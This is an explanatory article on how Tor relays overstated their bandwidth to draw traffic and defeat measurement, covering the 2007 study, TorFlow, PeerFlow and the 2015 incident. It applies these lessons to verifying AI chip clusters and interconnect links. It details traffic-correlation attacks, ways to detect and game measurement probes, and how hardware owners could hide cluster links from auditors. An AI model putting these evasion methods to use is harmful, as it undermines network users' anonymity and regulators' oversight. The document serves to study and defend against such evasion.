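# How Tor relays overstated their bandwidth, and what this implies for proving accelerator interconnect bandwidth and cluster membership

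## How Tor uses bandwidth figures, and why AI chip clusters raise the same question

Tor is a free network that lets people use the internet anonymously by passing their traffic through a series of volunteer-run servers called relays. Relays differ widely in speed, so Tor's software sends more traffic to those with higher bandwidth figures, where bandwidth is the amount of data a relay can forward per second. Each figure is based partly on what the relay reports about itself, and since 2007 researchers have shown that an operator who lies in that report attracts traffic the relay should not receive. The attempts to fix this, and the attacks on each fix, form a long public record of how hard it is to check the speed of someone else's machine remotely.

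A similar problem is emerging in AI governance, where an outsider would have to judge hardware that only its owner can inspect directly. Developers train the largest AI models on clusters of many thousands of specialised chips, and current training techniques need fast links between the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses how a regulator or auditor might confirm which chips make up such a cluster and where they are.

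### Three relays, two ends

A Tor user's software (the client) builds a path, called a circuit, through three relays: the guard, the middle relay, and the exit, which opens the connection to the website. While building the circuit, the client agrees on a separate encryption key with each relay. Data then moves in cells of 514 bytes each, and each relay adds or removes one layer of encryption, according to *FlashFlow* (Traudt, Jansen and Johnson, 2020), a proposal for a new way to measure relays. The guard therefore knows the user's internet address but not the destination, the exit knows the destination but not the user, and the middle relay knows only its two neighbours.

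This protection fails when one party runs both the guard and the exit of the same circuit. Encryption hides what the cells contain, but their timing and number remain visible. A page that arrives at the exit in three bursts also leaves the guard in three bursts a moment later. A party that sees both ends can match the two patterns and conclude that a particular user visited a particular site. Researchers call this traffic correlation, and it works without breaking the encryption or getting help from the middle relay.

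How often it works depends on how much of the network the party controls. If its relays serve as guard in a fraction *g* of circuits and as exit in a fraction *e*, and clients choose the two independently, the party controls both ends of a fraction *g* × *e*. With 1% of each position that is one circuit in 10,000, and with 10% of each it is one in 100. In practice the exposure is unevenly spread among users, because each client picks a small number of guards and keeps them for all its circuits, as Johnson, Jaggard and Syverson note in *Throwing Your Weight Around* (2023). In the 10% case, most users would never use one of the party's guards, but a user who had picked one would also use one of its exits in an average of one circuit in ten through that guard.

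Controlling even one end of a circuit is useful to an attacker. In October 2026, 333 of Tor's roughly 3,000 exit relays began to intercept remote-login connections, two months after attackers had broken into the servers. kaba.cx's *How I got over 300 Tor exit nodes removed* (2026) gives the account of a user who noticed. The attack depended only on the same attackers controlling a large share of the exits, and not on false bandwidth figures.

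### The authorities and the hourly list

Clients learn which relays exist from nine directory authorities, servers run by a few trusted people. Every hour the authorities vote on the list of relays and publish the result, called the consensus. *Tor still runs on altruism* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Tor's co-founder Roger Dingledine runs one of the nine and knows the other eight operators personally. An attacker who took over a majority of the authorities could attack the whole network, but the authorities also give Tor a way to remove relays. Two days after the October interceptions began, the compromised relays were marked "BadExit" in the consensus, and clients stopped using them as exits.

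The consensus lists a consensus weight for each relay, which sets how often clients choose that relay. The Tor Project, the non-profit that develops Tor, defines this weight as a value based on both the bandwidth the relay observed and the bandwidth the authorities measured. Bandwidth authorities are operators who run measuring software, and a directory authority uses their results in its vote. According to Traudt and colleagues, a newly listed relay gets no client traffic until a majority of the bandwidth authorities have measured it.

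Bandwidth authorities can get quite different results for the same relay. On 4 November 2026, five of the seven authorities had measured a relay named tp1, according to 1aeo's *View Relay "tp1"*, a statistics page built on Tor's public data. Their results ranged from 248 to 464, so the highest was nearly twice the lowest. The relay's consensus weight was the median, 376. Because Tor uses the median, one careless or dishonest authority cannot move a weight very far. The page gives these figures in megabits per second, but Johnson and colleagues advise reading a consensus weight as a number without a unit, because Tor's measurements are accurate only relative to one another.

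### From weight to traffic

Leaving aside for a moment the difference between guards, middles and exits, the client's rule is simple. A relay with weight $w_i$ is chosen with probability

$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j},$$

that is, its share of all the weight in the network. Take a network of four relays whose weights match what they can really carry, and then let the smallest, D, obtain a weight of 100 where it deserves 10.

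| Relay | Honest weight | Probability | Weight after D's false figure | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40% | 40 | 21.1% |
| B | 30 | 30% | 30 | 15.8% |
| C | 20 | 20% | 20 | 10.5% |
| D | 10 | 10% | 100 | 52.6% |

D now gets more than half of all selections without having added any hardware, and the other three relays lose almost half of theirs. Performance also suffers. With accurate weights, all four relays fill up together when total traffic reaches 100 units. With the false weight, D is full when total traffic reaches 19 units (10 divided by 0.526), while A, B and C are still mostly idle.

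D's weight went up tenfold but its share went up only about fivefold, because the false figure also swells the total. In general a relay with honest share *s* that multiplies its weight by *k* ends up with a share of

$$\frac{ks}{1+(k-1)s}.$$

When a small relay in a large network inflates its weight, its share of the total grows by almost the same factor, because the denominator is practically 1. The relay tp1 held 0.0238% of Tor's total weight; ten times the weight would have given it 0.2375%. The gain is larger for traffic correlation because it applies at both ends of the circuit. A party with an honest 1% of guard weight and 1% of exit weight that inflated both tenfold would go from holding both ends of one circuit in 10,000 to about one in 120.

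Real clients also adjust for a relay's position in the circuit. Some relays may serve as guards, some as exits, and some as both, and exit bandwidth is usually the scarcest. The consensus therefore includes positional weights $W_{xy}$ between 0 and 1, where *x* is a position in the circuit and *y* is a class of relay. According to Johnson and colleagues, a client picks an eligible relay for position *x* with probability proportional to $b \cdot W_{xy}$, where *b* is the relay's consensus weight. When exit bandwidth is scarce, the positional weights reserve exit relays for the exit position, and clients use other relays as guards and middles. This is why tp1, which cannot serve as an exit, had a 0.0499% share of the guard position and a 0.0187% share of the middle position.

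Positional weights don't reduce the effect of a false bandwidth figure, because *b* multiplies whichever weight applies. A false figure can also help a relay gain the better position of guard, since the authorities require guards to have a minimum bandwidth and a record of staying online.

### What the bandwidth terms mean

A relay's *capacity* is the highest rate at which it can carry traffic. Neither outsiders nor the relay's own software can measure this directly, because the software can only record the traffic that has passed through so far. Tor instead uses the *observed bandwidth*, the highest throughput that the relay reports having sustained for any ten seconds in the last five days. According to the Tor Project's *Bandwidth values in Tor*, relays take the lower of their best incoming and best outgoing rates, so data that a relay receives but never passes on doesn't raise its observed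 bandwidth.

Operators can also limit how much bandwidth their relays provide. The *advertised bandwidth* is the lower of the observed bandwidth and that limit. For tp1, the limit was 8.59 Gbit/s and the observed bandwidth was 313 Mbit/s, so it advertised 313 Mbit/s. In a 2014 message to a Tor mailing list, *New documentation for Tor Metrics website*, Karsten Loesing of the Tor Project called advertised and observed bandwidth "entirely self-reported by relays" but said that third parties verify the consensus weight "to some extent".

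Observed bandwidth can be wrong even when no one cheats. A new relay has forwarded nothing yet, so its figure is low even if the machine is fast. A relay that clients seldom use doesn't carry enough traffic to record ten fast seconds, and its low figure gives it a low weight, which may keep clients from using it more. Traudt and colleagues list these cases and one in which the figure may be too high. If other programs on the same server use bandwidth only occasionally, a relay's best ten seconds may overstate what it can usually offer.

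A dishonest relay's *inflation factor* is the weight or capacity credited to it, divided by what its real resources justify. Because a weight has no unit, the justified weight is defined as what an honest relay on the same hardware would receive. In the four-relay example, D's inflation factor is 10. Traudt and colleagues calculate that their proposed system would limit the factor to 1.33, so a relay able to carry 300 Mbit/s could get credit for at most about 400 Mbit/s.

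### The network in 2026

An average of more than four million people were using Tor at any given moment between January and September 2026, according to *Tor is Powered by you* (arturom, 2026), a post on the Tor Project's blog. At the start of December, the network listed 10,322 relays, 485 of them offline, according to the *Tor Network Health Dashboard*, a Nothing to Hide site that processes Tor's public data. Their combined bandwidth was 1,338 Gbit/s. The dashboard also gives a running total of the traffic actually carried, which is 5,120 petabytes over a five-year history (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). In August 2019, about 6,500 relays were forwarding some 200 Gbit/s.

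Users could never get the full 1,338 Gbit/s out of the network. Their data crosses three relays, so the most they could get is a third of the total, or about 446 Gbit/s, and the exits together report slightly less than that, 426 Gbit/s. According to the Tor Project's statistics page, *Traffic*, the total is the sum of the available bandwidth that relays and bridges (unlisted entry servers) report to the authorities. A relay that overstates its bandwidth therefore inflates the published total as well as its own share of the traffic.

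Ownership is more concentrated than the number of relays suggests. In mid-October 2026, a single operator's 348 relays held 6.74% of all consensus weight, according to Nothing to Hide's *families by bandwidth*. They held 10.81% of the guard position but only 1.19% of the exit position. Anyone can calculate these shares because the operator declares the relays as its own, but nobody can do the same for a party that hides its relays behind many names.

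### Inside an AI cluster

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a data-centre GPU (a graphics processor adapted for this purpose). A server holds several accelerators, an ordinary processor that manages them, and network cards that connect the server to others. Servers stand in racks, which are cabinets with shared power and cooling. A cluster is a set of accelerators, usually spread over many racks, networked to work on one job. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that a typical cluster for the most advanced models has more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators.

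The interconnect is all the links that carry data between accelerators, and these links differ greatly in speed. The fastest, such as Nvidia's NVLink, run directly from chip to chip over short distances. They join the accelerators within a server and, in some newer designs, across a whole rack. Data going to another rack normally passes through a network card and one or more switches, and each accelerator gets much less bandwidth on that route. Accelerators in the same server can also exchange data through the general-purpose PCIe connection to the main processor, which is slower than the direct links. O'Gara and colleagues expect that using PCIe to get around a restriction on the direct links would reduce performance.

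Training makes heavy use of these links because the model and its data are split across the chips. Each accelerator computes its part, then needs results from the others before it can continue. If the links are slow, expensive chips sit idle. Engineers therefore put the heaviest traffic on the links within a server or rack and leave lighter traffic to the network between racks. A thousand accelerators connected only by ordinary internet links are much less useful for training than a thousand in one hall.

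A verifier, the party checking a claim about hardware, might ask a prover, the party making the claim, about link speed and cluster membership for several reasons. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators, but O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that large numbers have reached restricted countries. A chip that the register places in one data centre may be running in another country, or another device may be responding in its place. Membership matters because a developer that must report its large training runs could report only half the accelerators involved. Link speed matters because it distinguishes a cluster that can train a frontier model from a collection of chips that only share an owner, though this test will weaken as developers get better at training across slow or distant connections. Several proposals would have the hardware itself prove which chips it connects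 to, or even limit them.

A Tor relay operator who wants to spy on users has a reason to overstate bandwidth and hardly ever a reason to understate it, but an accelerator owner might want to do either. Overstating link bandwidth could make chips that have been resold or scattered look like an intact cluster, while understating it or hiding links could make one large training cluster look like several small ones. A test that sends traffic over a link can catch overstated bandwidth, because a link cannot carry data faster than its capacity. The test is much less useful for catching understated or hidden links, because an owner can always make a fast link run slowly.

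## The 2007 study of relays believed on their word

Tor's clients originally chose relays uniformly at random. As relays of very different speeds joined, the developers changed the software to prefer relays with high bandwidth and long uptime (time running without interruption). Each relay reported its own figures, which the directory authorities published and nobody checked. *Low-Resource Routing Attacks Against Tor* (Bauer, McCoy et al., 2007) measured how much a dishonest operator could gain from this.

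A relay could raise its chance of being chosen for either end of a circuit by making false claims. A client picked its exit relay with probability roughly proportional to the relay's claimed bandwidth. Each client also kept three guards to use as entry relays, chosen from those that the authorities marked "fast" and "stable". A relay got both marks just by claiming more bandwidth and a longer uptime than the median relay. No one compared the claimed bandwidth with the speed users actually got, so a computer on a home cable connection could look like a university server.

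### The attacker and the test network

Bauer and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs a few relays and sees only the traffic that passes through them, but can delay, alter or drop it. Tor's designers had claimed resistance to attackers of this kind. Their estimate assumed uniform selection, under which an attacker with *m* of *N* relays holds both ends of about $(m/N)^2$ of circuits. Since a relay can appear only once in a circuit, the more exact figure is

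$$\frac{m}{N}\cdot\frac{m-1}{N-1}.$$

The attack had to work without carrying much traffic, because a slow relay that attracts a lot of traffic can't carry it. Building a circuit takes a fixed sequence of messages, and their timing is recognisable at both the guard and the exit. The malicious relays logged these messages, and a program matched the logs to link a user to an exit before the user had sent any data. A relay therefore needed only enough bandwidth to accept new circuits. According to the paper, the malicious relays also dropped circuits in which they did not control both the guard and the exit, which made the client try again.

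At Dingledine's request, the researchers ran the attack on PlanetLab, a worldwide set of computers for network research, instead of the live network. On the live network, they checked only that false figures from a single test relay would spread. The PlanetLab experiment took place in October 2006. A survey of the real network two months earlier had found about 420 relays forwarding at least 5 KB/s, with a combined bandwidth of 104 MB/s (1 MB/s is 8 Mbit/s). The researchers built two small networks with a mix of fast and slow relays similar to the real network's, one with 40 honest relays and one with 60.

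Simulated users fetched web pages and files for two hours while each network settled. The researchers then erased the clients' stored guards so that every client behaved like a new one. They added the malicious relays and ran the network for another two hours. Each malicious relay claimed a long uptime and a bandwidth of 1.5 MB/s, 75 times the 20 KB/s it could carry.

### What the false claims achieved

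The table shows the results of the four runs. For comparison, its last two columns give the predicted share of circuits the attacker would control at both ends, first if clients chose relays uniformly, then if they chose both ends purely in proportion to claimed bandwidth.

| Honest + malicious relays | Malicious share of real bandwidth | Malicious share of claimed bandwidth | Circuits linked end to end | Uniform choice | Choice by claims alone |
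|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 + 2 | 0.38% | 22% | 8.9% (425 of 4,774) | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| 40 + 4 | 0.76% | 37% | 33.6% (3,422 of 10,199) | 0.63% | 11.0% |
| 60 + 3 | 0.38% | 22% | 11.1% (535 of 4,839) | 0.15% | 3.6% |
| 60 + 6 | 0.76% | 36% | 46.4% (6,291 of 13,568) | 0.70% | 11.8% |

Six relays with less than 1% of the network's real bandwidth held both ends of almost half the circuits, about 66 times the share they would have held if relays were chosen uniformly at random.

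The false bandwidth figures explain only part of this. Alone, they would give an expected share of about 12% in the largest run, and the measured share is three to four times the expected one in every run. Bauer and colleagues also point to dropped circuits, which gave the attacker more chances, and to honest relays that turned clients away when full. It is unclear how much the dropping contributed, because the first version of the study, *Low-Resource Routing Attacks Against Anonymous Systems* (2007), has the same circuit counts but describes dropping as a possible extension of the attack.

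That first version also measured how evenly circuits were spread over the relays. The score was the entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, divided by $\log_2 N$, where $p_i$ is the probability that relay *i* is on a circuit and $N$ is the number of relays, so a perfectly even spread scores 1. The score was about 0.9 without malicious relays and fell to 0.49 with six of them in the larger network.

The experiment may have overstated the attack's success in some ways and understated it in another. It covered only new clients, and a client that already had honest guards would be safe until it needed to replace one. The matching program made just 12 wrong links across all four runs, but the researchers say that the light, uniform test traffic may have made matching easier. Every test relay could serve as an exit, whereas about half of real relays restricted what they would forward, so the malicious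 relays would have faced less competition for the exit position on the live network.

In February 2007, *Don't stop using Tor* (Zuckerman, 2007) reported the Tor developers' reply that an attack like this "would leave fingerprints all over the Tor directories" and that they had never seen one in the wild. In July, a message in *Exit Balancing Patch* (coderman, 2007), a thread on the Tor developers' mailing list, described a suspicious case. A relay that had averaged 210 to 260 KB/s for weeks went to 20.5 MB/s, then soon dropped to 6.1 MB/s, which still put it at the top of the list. The message doesn't establish whether the operator was lying.

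A jump of eighty times or more in a relay's advertised bandwidth is easy to spot. But 32 relays advertised more than 1.5 MB/s at the time, so a new relay that advertised 1.5 MB/s from its first day would have looked ordinary, though forty such relays arriving together might have stood out.

### A ceiling on the credited figure

When the experiment ran, Tor clients already had one defence against inflated bandwidth claims, which was to treat any claim above a fixed ceiling as equal to the ceiling. Dingledine raised the ceiling from 800 KB/s to 1 MB/s in February 2005 with the code change *backport* (2005), and to 2 MB/s in April with *be willing to load balance over up to 2mB, not 1mB* (2005). In December, *load balance a bit better* (2005) lowered it to 1.5 MB/s, with the comment "this might slow things down more, or it might not". The test relays in the 2007 study claimed exactly this maximum.

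Dingledine (2007) explained in the *Exit Balancing Patch* thread that the ceiling was partly a performance measure, because some relays with fast connections had processors too slow for the traffic Tor sent them. He also expected it to stop an attacker from listing so many absurdly fast relays that the median rose and honest relays lost their guard status. He then found in the code that the authorities didn't apply the ceiling when they calculated the median, so that attack worked. The developers fixed this in July 2007 by treating any relay with at least 250 KB/s as having enough bandwidth to be a guard, whatever the median. This protected fast honest relays from displacement, though an operator who overstated a relay's bandwidth could still get it to qualify.

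The ceiling does limit how much a single relay can overstate its bandwidth. The inflation factor can't exceed *C*/*c*, where *C* is the ceiling and *c* is the bandwidth the relay can really carry. With a ceiling of 1.5 MB/s, the limit is 75 for a relay with 20 KB/s and 1 for a relay with 1.5 MB/s. But the ceiling also diverts traffic from honest relays whose bandwidth exceeds it. Several had close to 5 MB/s, and clients sent them less than a third of the traffic their bandwidth justified, while slower relays received the excess.

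In August 2007 the developers raised the ceiling to 10 MB/s. Dingledine (2007) estimated in *Tor 0.2.0.6-alpha is out* that this and two other changes to load balancing could quadruple the network's effective capacity. The higher ceiling also let a 20 KB/s relay overstate its bandwidth by a factor of up to 500, compared with 75 before.

Against an attacker with many relays, a ceiling does much less. If honest relays have a combined credited bandwidth *H*, then *n* malicious relays that each claim the ceiling get a share of

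$$\frac{nC}{H+nC}.$$

The table uses the 2006 network, with *H* at 104 MB/s, and malicious relays that can each carry 20 KB/s.

| Malicious relays | Their real bandwidth | Share with a 1.5 MB/s ceiling | Share with a 10 MB/s ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 MB/s | 1.4% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 0.2 MB/s | 12.6% | 49.0% |
| 40 | 0.8 MB/s | 36.6% | 79.4% |
| 100 | 2 MB/s | 59.1% | 90.6% |

Under the lower ceiling, forty relays would have claimed about the same share of the real network as the six malicious relays claimed in the largest test. Together they would have needed less than 1 MB/s of real bandwidth. The share approaches 100% as the attacker adds relays, so the ceiling only determines how many relays the attacker needs. Whether the ceiling protects the network therefore depends on what each extra relay costs.

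### A limit on relays per address

In 2006, adding a relay took almost no extra resources. Bauer and colleagues registered 20 relays on a single internet (IP) address in their test network, and in principle one address could have held 65,535. When one party poses as many participants like this, it is called a Sybil attack. In March 2007, two of the researchers proposed a limit in Tor Proposal 109, *No more than one server per IP address* (Bauer and McCoy, 2007).

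Tor clients already refused to put two relays from the same block of 65,536 neighbouring addresses (a "/16") in one circuit, so an attacker with a single address couldn't hold both ends. But Dingledine (2007), in *Sybil Attack Countermeasures*, pointed out that many relays in one place were still dangerous, because together they could get round the bandwidth ceiling on each relay. He suggested applying the limit to whole /16 blocks, and perhaps capping the total bandwidth claimed in one place instead of the number of relays. He was also wary of turning away volunteers when Tor was short of bandwidth. Some had good reason to run two relays on one address. One operator was offering 10 MB/s, most of which went unused under the ceiling, and Dingledine had advised him to run a second relay.

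Nick Mathewson, another Tor developer, objected that /16 blocks cover a much larger area in some places than in others. He wrote in *Proposal 109* (Mathewson, 2007) that he had first thought the proposal was "a silly bandaid that will never solve the Sybil attack". He came to support it because it would at least force attackers to obtain more addresses. He favoured limiting each address to three relays and a combined bandwidth of 8 MB/s.

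In July, Mathewson's *Implement proposal 109* (2007) added only the limit on the number of relays per address to the code. It has the note "We don't actually do this part here" beside the bandwidth limit. If an address had too many relays, the authorities preferred those that were running and then those with the higher bandwidth setting, another figure the relays supplied. In October, *Tweak the implementation of proposal 109 slightly* (2007) cut the limit to two, or five at the address of a directory authority.

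Leaving out the bandwidth limit mattered because the ceiling rose at almost the same time. Suppose an attacker wants 60 MB/s of credited bandwidth, the amount that forty relays could claim under the old ceiling. With three relays per address and the old ceiling of 1.5 MB/s per relay, each address can claim 4.5 MB/s, so the attacker needs 14 addresses. With two relays per address and the new ceiling of 10 MB/s, each address can claim 20 MB/s, so the attacker needs only three. Under the omitted limit of 8 MB/s per address, the attacker would have needed eight.

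The limit on relays per address helped, but by the end of 2007 a liar could gain over four times as much from each address as the old ceiling would have allowed. Even a strict limit would only have made the attack harder for those able to rent addresses or take over other people's computers. Relay operators made a similar complaint in Nothing to hide's *Increasing Tor relays per IP address* (2023), arguing that the limit burdened honest operators and would hardly hold back a well-organised attacker.

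### Replacing claims with measurements

Uptime went through the same sequence as bandwidth, but much faster. Bauer and McCoy (2007), in *Uptime Sanity Checking*, proposed a ceiling on claimed uptime, modelled on the one for bandwidth. By August the authorities were keeping their own records of how long relays ran between failures, and once they had four days of data they used those records instead of the relay's claim. Uptime is easy to check, since an occasional small message shows whether a relay is still online.

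Checking bandwidth takes far more traffic. Bauer and colleagues expected that continuous tests would overload the few directory servers, and that occasional tests would miss a relay that served the tester well and other users badly. Having relays test one another would add load to the whole network and still miss such a relay.

Their first version proposed that clients use their own experience instead. A client would start by giving each relay a score equal to its share of claimed bandwidth. After using a circuit, it would compare the speed it got with the lowest of the three relays' claims. It would raise all three scores if the circuit was at least that fast and lower them if it wasn't, by

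$$c = N\prod_{j=1}^{3}\frac{a_j}{\sum_i b_i},$$

where $a_j$ is the claim of the *j*th relay in the circuit, and the sum covers the claims $b_i$ of all *N* relays. Large claims thus put more of a relay's score at risk. An honest relay would sometimes take the blame for a bad neighbour, but over many circuits the relays that kept turning up in slow ones would stand out. One client would need a long time to collect enough circuits. Clients could learn faster by pooling their scores, but the scores would reveal which relays each client had used, so the researchers suggested reporting them under pseudonyms.

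Honest self-reports were also a poor guide to the speed users would get. Snader and Borisov (2008), in *A Tune-up for Tor*, downloaded a 1 MB file through Tor about 22,000 times, picking the middle relay at random each time. Advertised bandwidth consistently overestimated download speed, because a relay divides its capacity among all the circuits using it. The correlation between advertised bandwidth and download speed, on logarithmic scales, was 0.57. Predictions from earlier downloads through the same relay reached 0.63. This improvement was modest, and the stronger argument for testing relays was that they could lie about their bandwidth.

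Some Tor users still preferred the relay's own figure, because a relay can measure traffic on all its connections, while an outside tester can measure only the traffic on its own. Mathewson (2010), in *Path-spec*, agreed that a relay has the best information about its own usage, but answered that others have "no guarantee whatsoever" that it is reporting truthfully. He called the ceiling a "hackish workaround" that had left fast relays underused. By then clients had stopped applying it to the figures in the consensus, where a system called TorFlow had begun to correct relays' self-reported figures using test downloads.

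## TorFlow: test downloads multiplied by self-reports

TorFlow is a set of programs that download files through Tor relays and time the downloads. The directory authorities that ran it became Tor's first bandwidth authorities. They scaled each relay's self-reported bandwidth up or down according to the speed of the test downloads through that relay.

Mike Perry, a Tor developer, designed the system to spread users more evenly. In *TorFlow*, Perry (2009) reasoned that in a well-balanced network every download should run at the same speed, whichever relays carry it. If downloads through one relay are slower than average, that relay has too many users for its capacity and should get a lower weight. In *Computing Bandwidth Adjustments*, Perry (2009) explains that he chose download speed as the sign of overload because the alternatives, circuit failure rate and circuit build time, both changed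 a lot between day and night.

### From test download to vote

Loesing, Perry and Gibson (2011), in *Bandwidth Scanner specification*, describe the procedure as it ran in 2011.

1. TorFlow sorts the relays and cuts the list into slices of 50, so that it tests similar relays together. Four copies of the program work on different parts of the list, because a single slice can take hours.
2. Within a slice, it picks two relays, starting with those it has tested least, and builds a circuit through them. The second must be an exit, because the test file is on a server outside Tor.
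3. It downloads the file and divides the bytes received by the time taken. The files range from 128 KB for the slowest relays to 8 MB for the fastest.
4. It repeats this until every relay in the slice has been in at least five tests, then averages each relay's results. To stop a relay from losing out because of slow partners, it then takes a second average that leaves out the downloads slower than the first.
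5. Every hour, it gathers the latest results for all relays and calculates a weight for each. The directory authority uses these weights in its vote.

Slices matter because a circuit is only as fast as its slower relay. If TorFlow paired a fast relay with a slow one, the fast relay would look slow as well.

The weight of relay *i* is

$$w_i = a_i\cdot\frac{m_i}{\bar m},$$

where $a_i$ is the relay's advertised bandwidth, $m_i$ is its average speed in the tests, and $\bar m$ is the mean test speed of all measured relays. A relay that advertises 40 Mbit/s and tests at one and a half times the mean gets a weight of 60.

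### A tenfold lie after the correction

Suppose a relay can carry 10 Mbit/s and the mean test speed in the network is 2 Mbit/s. If the relay reports this capacity accurately and has its fair share of users, it also tests at 2 Mbit/s and gets a weight of 10. If it then advertises 100 Mbit/s, its weight jumps, more clients choose it, and each gets a smaller part of its capacity. The test downloads also slow down, so TorFlow then lowers the weight.

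| Situation | Advertised bandwidth | Test speed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest relay | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Tenfold claim, before new clients arrive | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Tenfold claim, when load and weight balance | 100 | 0.63 | 31.6 |

The last row assumes that the number of users is proportional to the weight and that the relay divides its capacity evenly among them. With 3.16 times its fair share of users, the relay gives each download 1/3.16 of the mean speed, and 100 divided by 3.16 is again 31.6. In general, if *c* is the relay's capacity, then $m_i/\bar m = c/w_i$, and the weight balances at

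$$w_i=\sqrt{a_i\,c}.$$

A relay that multiplies its claim by *k* therefore increases its weight by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. Real weights would fluctuate around this value because the tests lag behind the load. A tenfold exaggeration yields about a threefold gain, and an operator who wants a tenfold gain can exaggerate a hundredfold. *DiProber* (2022), a proposal for measuring relays without their self-reports, calls inflating the reported figure the simplest and most effective attack on TorFlow.

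Perry's first formula would have handled this lie better because it multiplied the test ratio by the relay's current consensus weight instead of its self-report. Each round of tests would have lowered an overloaded relay's weight further, until the relay's speed matched the mean and its original claim no longer mattered. By 2011 the calculation started again from the self-report every hour, so a false report kept inflating the relay's weight.

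Honest relays are also at a disadvantage because they can report only traffic they have carried. The test downloads help a little by giving new relays something to report, as the Tor Project's *How Bandwidth Scanners Monitor The Tor Network* explains. Traudt and colleagues compared relays' advertised bandwidths over ten years with the highest figure each had advertised in the preceding year. In the median hour, the relays' combined advertised bandwidth was 36% below the sum of those highs. With average test results, a relay that always advertised its high would have received about 1.6 times the weight of a typical relay with the same capacity, without claiming more than it could deliver.

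### Relays that recognise a test

TorFlow's other fault, besides its reliance on self-reports, was that relays could tell a test from ordinary use. The correction works only if a relay treats both alike. A relay that recognises tests can serve them at full speed and neglect everyone else, so its test speed no longer falls as more users arrive. In the example above, the tenfold lie would keep its full tenfold effect.

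TorFlow's tests were easy to recognise because they came from a few fixed addresses, used two relays instead of three, and fetched files of standard sizes from a known server. In his 2009 proposal, Perry acknowledged that relays could give the testers better service. He suggested moving the tests to other addresses, but didn't think this would be foolproof. He also argued that the weakness left Tor no worse off, since relays could already lie about their bandwidth.

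That was a reasonable argument for introducing the tests, but the weakness also limited what a better formula could achieve. Perry's first formula made the effect of a false self-report fade, but it would have let the gains from favoured tests compound. A relay that always tested at twice the mean would have gained 75% in weight each round, or a factor of 16 after five rounds.

Jansen, Vaidya and Sherr (2019), in *Point Break*, checked how easily a relay could spot the tests on the live network. They ran one slow relay with software that looked for the tests' pattern, and within 48 hours it had picked out six addresses. One belonged to a copy of TorFlow that they were running as a control. The other five matched the number of measuring servers Tor had, and the software found no more over the next few days.

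Disguising the tests is hard. Adding a third relay would remove the most obvious sign, but Sendner, Stang and colleagues (2024), in *MirageFlow*, trained a classifier that still told test traffic from user traffic in three-relay circuits. It used packet headers and timing, took less than half a millisecond, and had an F1 score (a measure that counts both missed and false detections) of 99%. Johnson, Jansen and colleagues (2017) also note in *PeerFlow* that ordinary clients rarely use some guards and exits as middle relays, so a test that puts them there looks unusual. If the test instead uses them as the first or last relay, they see either where it came from or where it is going.

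### Where the factor of 177 comes from

The factor of 177 comes from *PeerFlow*, which tests TorFlow before proposing to replace it with a system in which relays measure each other. Johnson and colleagues credit Thill with showing earlier that relays could recognise TorFlow's tests and treat them differently.

For their own test, they simulated a Tor network with 498 relays, 7,500 clients, four directory authorities and one bandwidth authority running TorFlow. The attacker was an exit relay with a 300 Mbit/s connection. It behaved honestly in three runs, and in six others it advertised 125,000 KB/s (1 Gbit/s, over three times the speed of its connection) and forwarded only test traffic.

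| | Median throughput | Median share of consensus weight |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 22.5 MiB/s | 7% |
| Attacking | 0.2 MiB/s | 11% |

The inflation factor compares the weight the relay got for each unit of traffic it carried, before and after:

$$\frac{11/0.2}{7/22.5}=\frac{11}{7}\times\frac{22.5}{0.2}\approx 1.57\times 112.5\approx 177.$$

Nearly all of this comes from the relay carrying less traffic. Its traffic fell to less than a hundredth of the earlier level, while its weight rose by little more than half. The figure therefore measures how little traffic an attacker has to carry for a given weight. The relay kept its fast connection, which it needed for the tests, so an operator with a slow connection couldn't expect the same result.

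The factor is also less precise than it looks, because the median throughput is rounded to 0.2 MiB/s. A median of 0.15 MiB/s would give a factor of 236, and 0.25 MiB/s would give 141. The attacking relay's share of the weight also varied, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

Johnson and colleagues estimate that an attacker with 1% of Tor's bandwidth could draw 64% of client connections. This figure comes from the earlier share formula with *s* = 0.01 and *k* = 177, which gives 1.77/2.76. The estimate assumes that a large group of relays could repeat what one relay did in the simulation.

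A relay that does not carry users' data can still help identify those users, because the matching in the 2007 study needed only the messages that set up a circuit.

The experiment combined both faults, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also exploited a smaller defect. TorFlow did not check the length of the downloaded file or the server's certificate, so an exit relay could send back a short fake file. Checking both would fix this defect, but it wouldn't stop a relay from favouring test downloads over other traffic.

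### The relays of December 2015

An accident exposed the first fault on the live network. On 10 December 2015, a handful of new relays gained so much weight that clients would have picked one of them as the exit more than 36% of the time. nusenu (2015) reported them on a Tor mailing list about 15 hours after they first appeared, in *single entity running >36% exit probability with 5 relays*.

The relays belonged to Rob Jansen of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who worked on *PeerFlow*. Jansen (2015) answered in the same thread that he had been looking for a way to help new relays reach an accurate weight sooner, and had misconfigured it. He took the relays down. nusenu asked why a false claim should matter when bandwidth authorities measure the relays. Jansen replied that TorFlow must be combining its measurements with the reported values. He had just opened a ticket about this in Tor's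 bug tracker, *TorFlow should ignore self-reported bandwidths when measuring relays* (robgjansen, 2015).

The archived votes for one of the relays, which starlight (2015) posted on the ticket, support his account. The relay claimed 1,280 million bytes per second, or 1,280,000 KB/s. The last column shows each vote divided by that claim, which is apparently the correction TorFlow applied.

| Authority and time | Vote | Vote divided by claim |
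|---|---|---|
| longclaw, 14:00 | 2,150,000 | 1.68 |
| moria1, 14:00 | 2,150,000 | 1.68 |
| maatuska, 14:00 | 1,280,000 | 1.00 |
| longclaw, 16:00 | 305,000 | 0.24 |

Two of the three authorities had set their figures above the false claim. A new relay has few users and most of its capacity is free, so test downloads through it run faster than average, and the formula raised the relay's figure above its claim for that reason. Longclaw later cut its figure to about a quarter of the claim, but the other two stayed high, and at 18:00 the median still equalled the claim. The median gave no protection because the authorities had all started from the same false claim.

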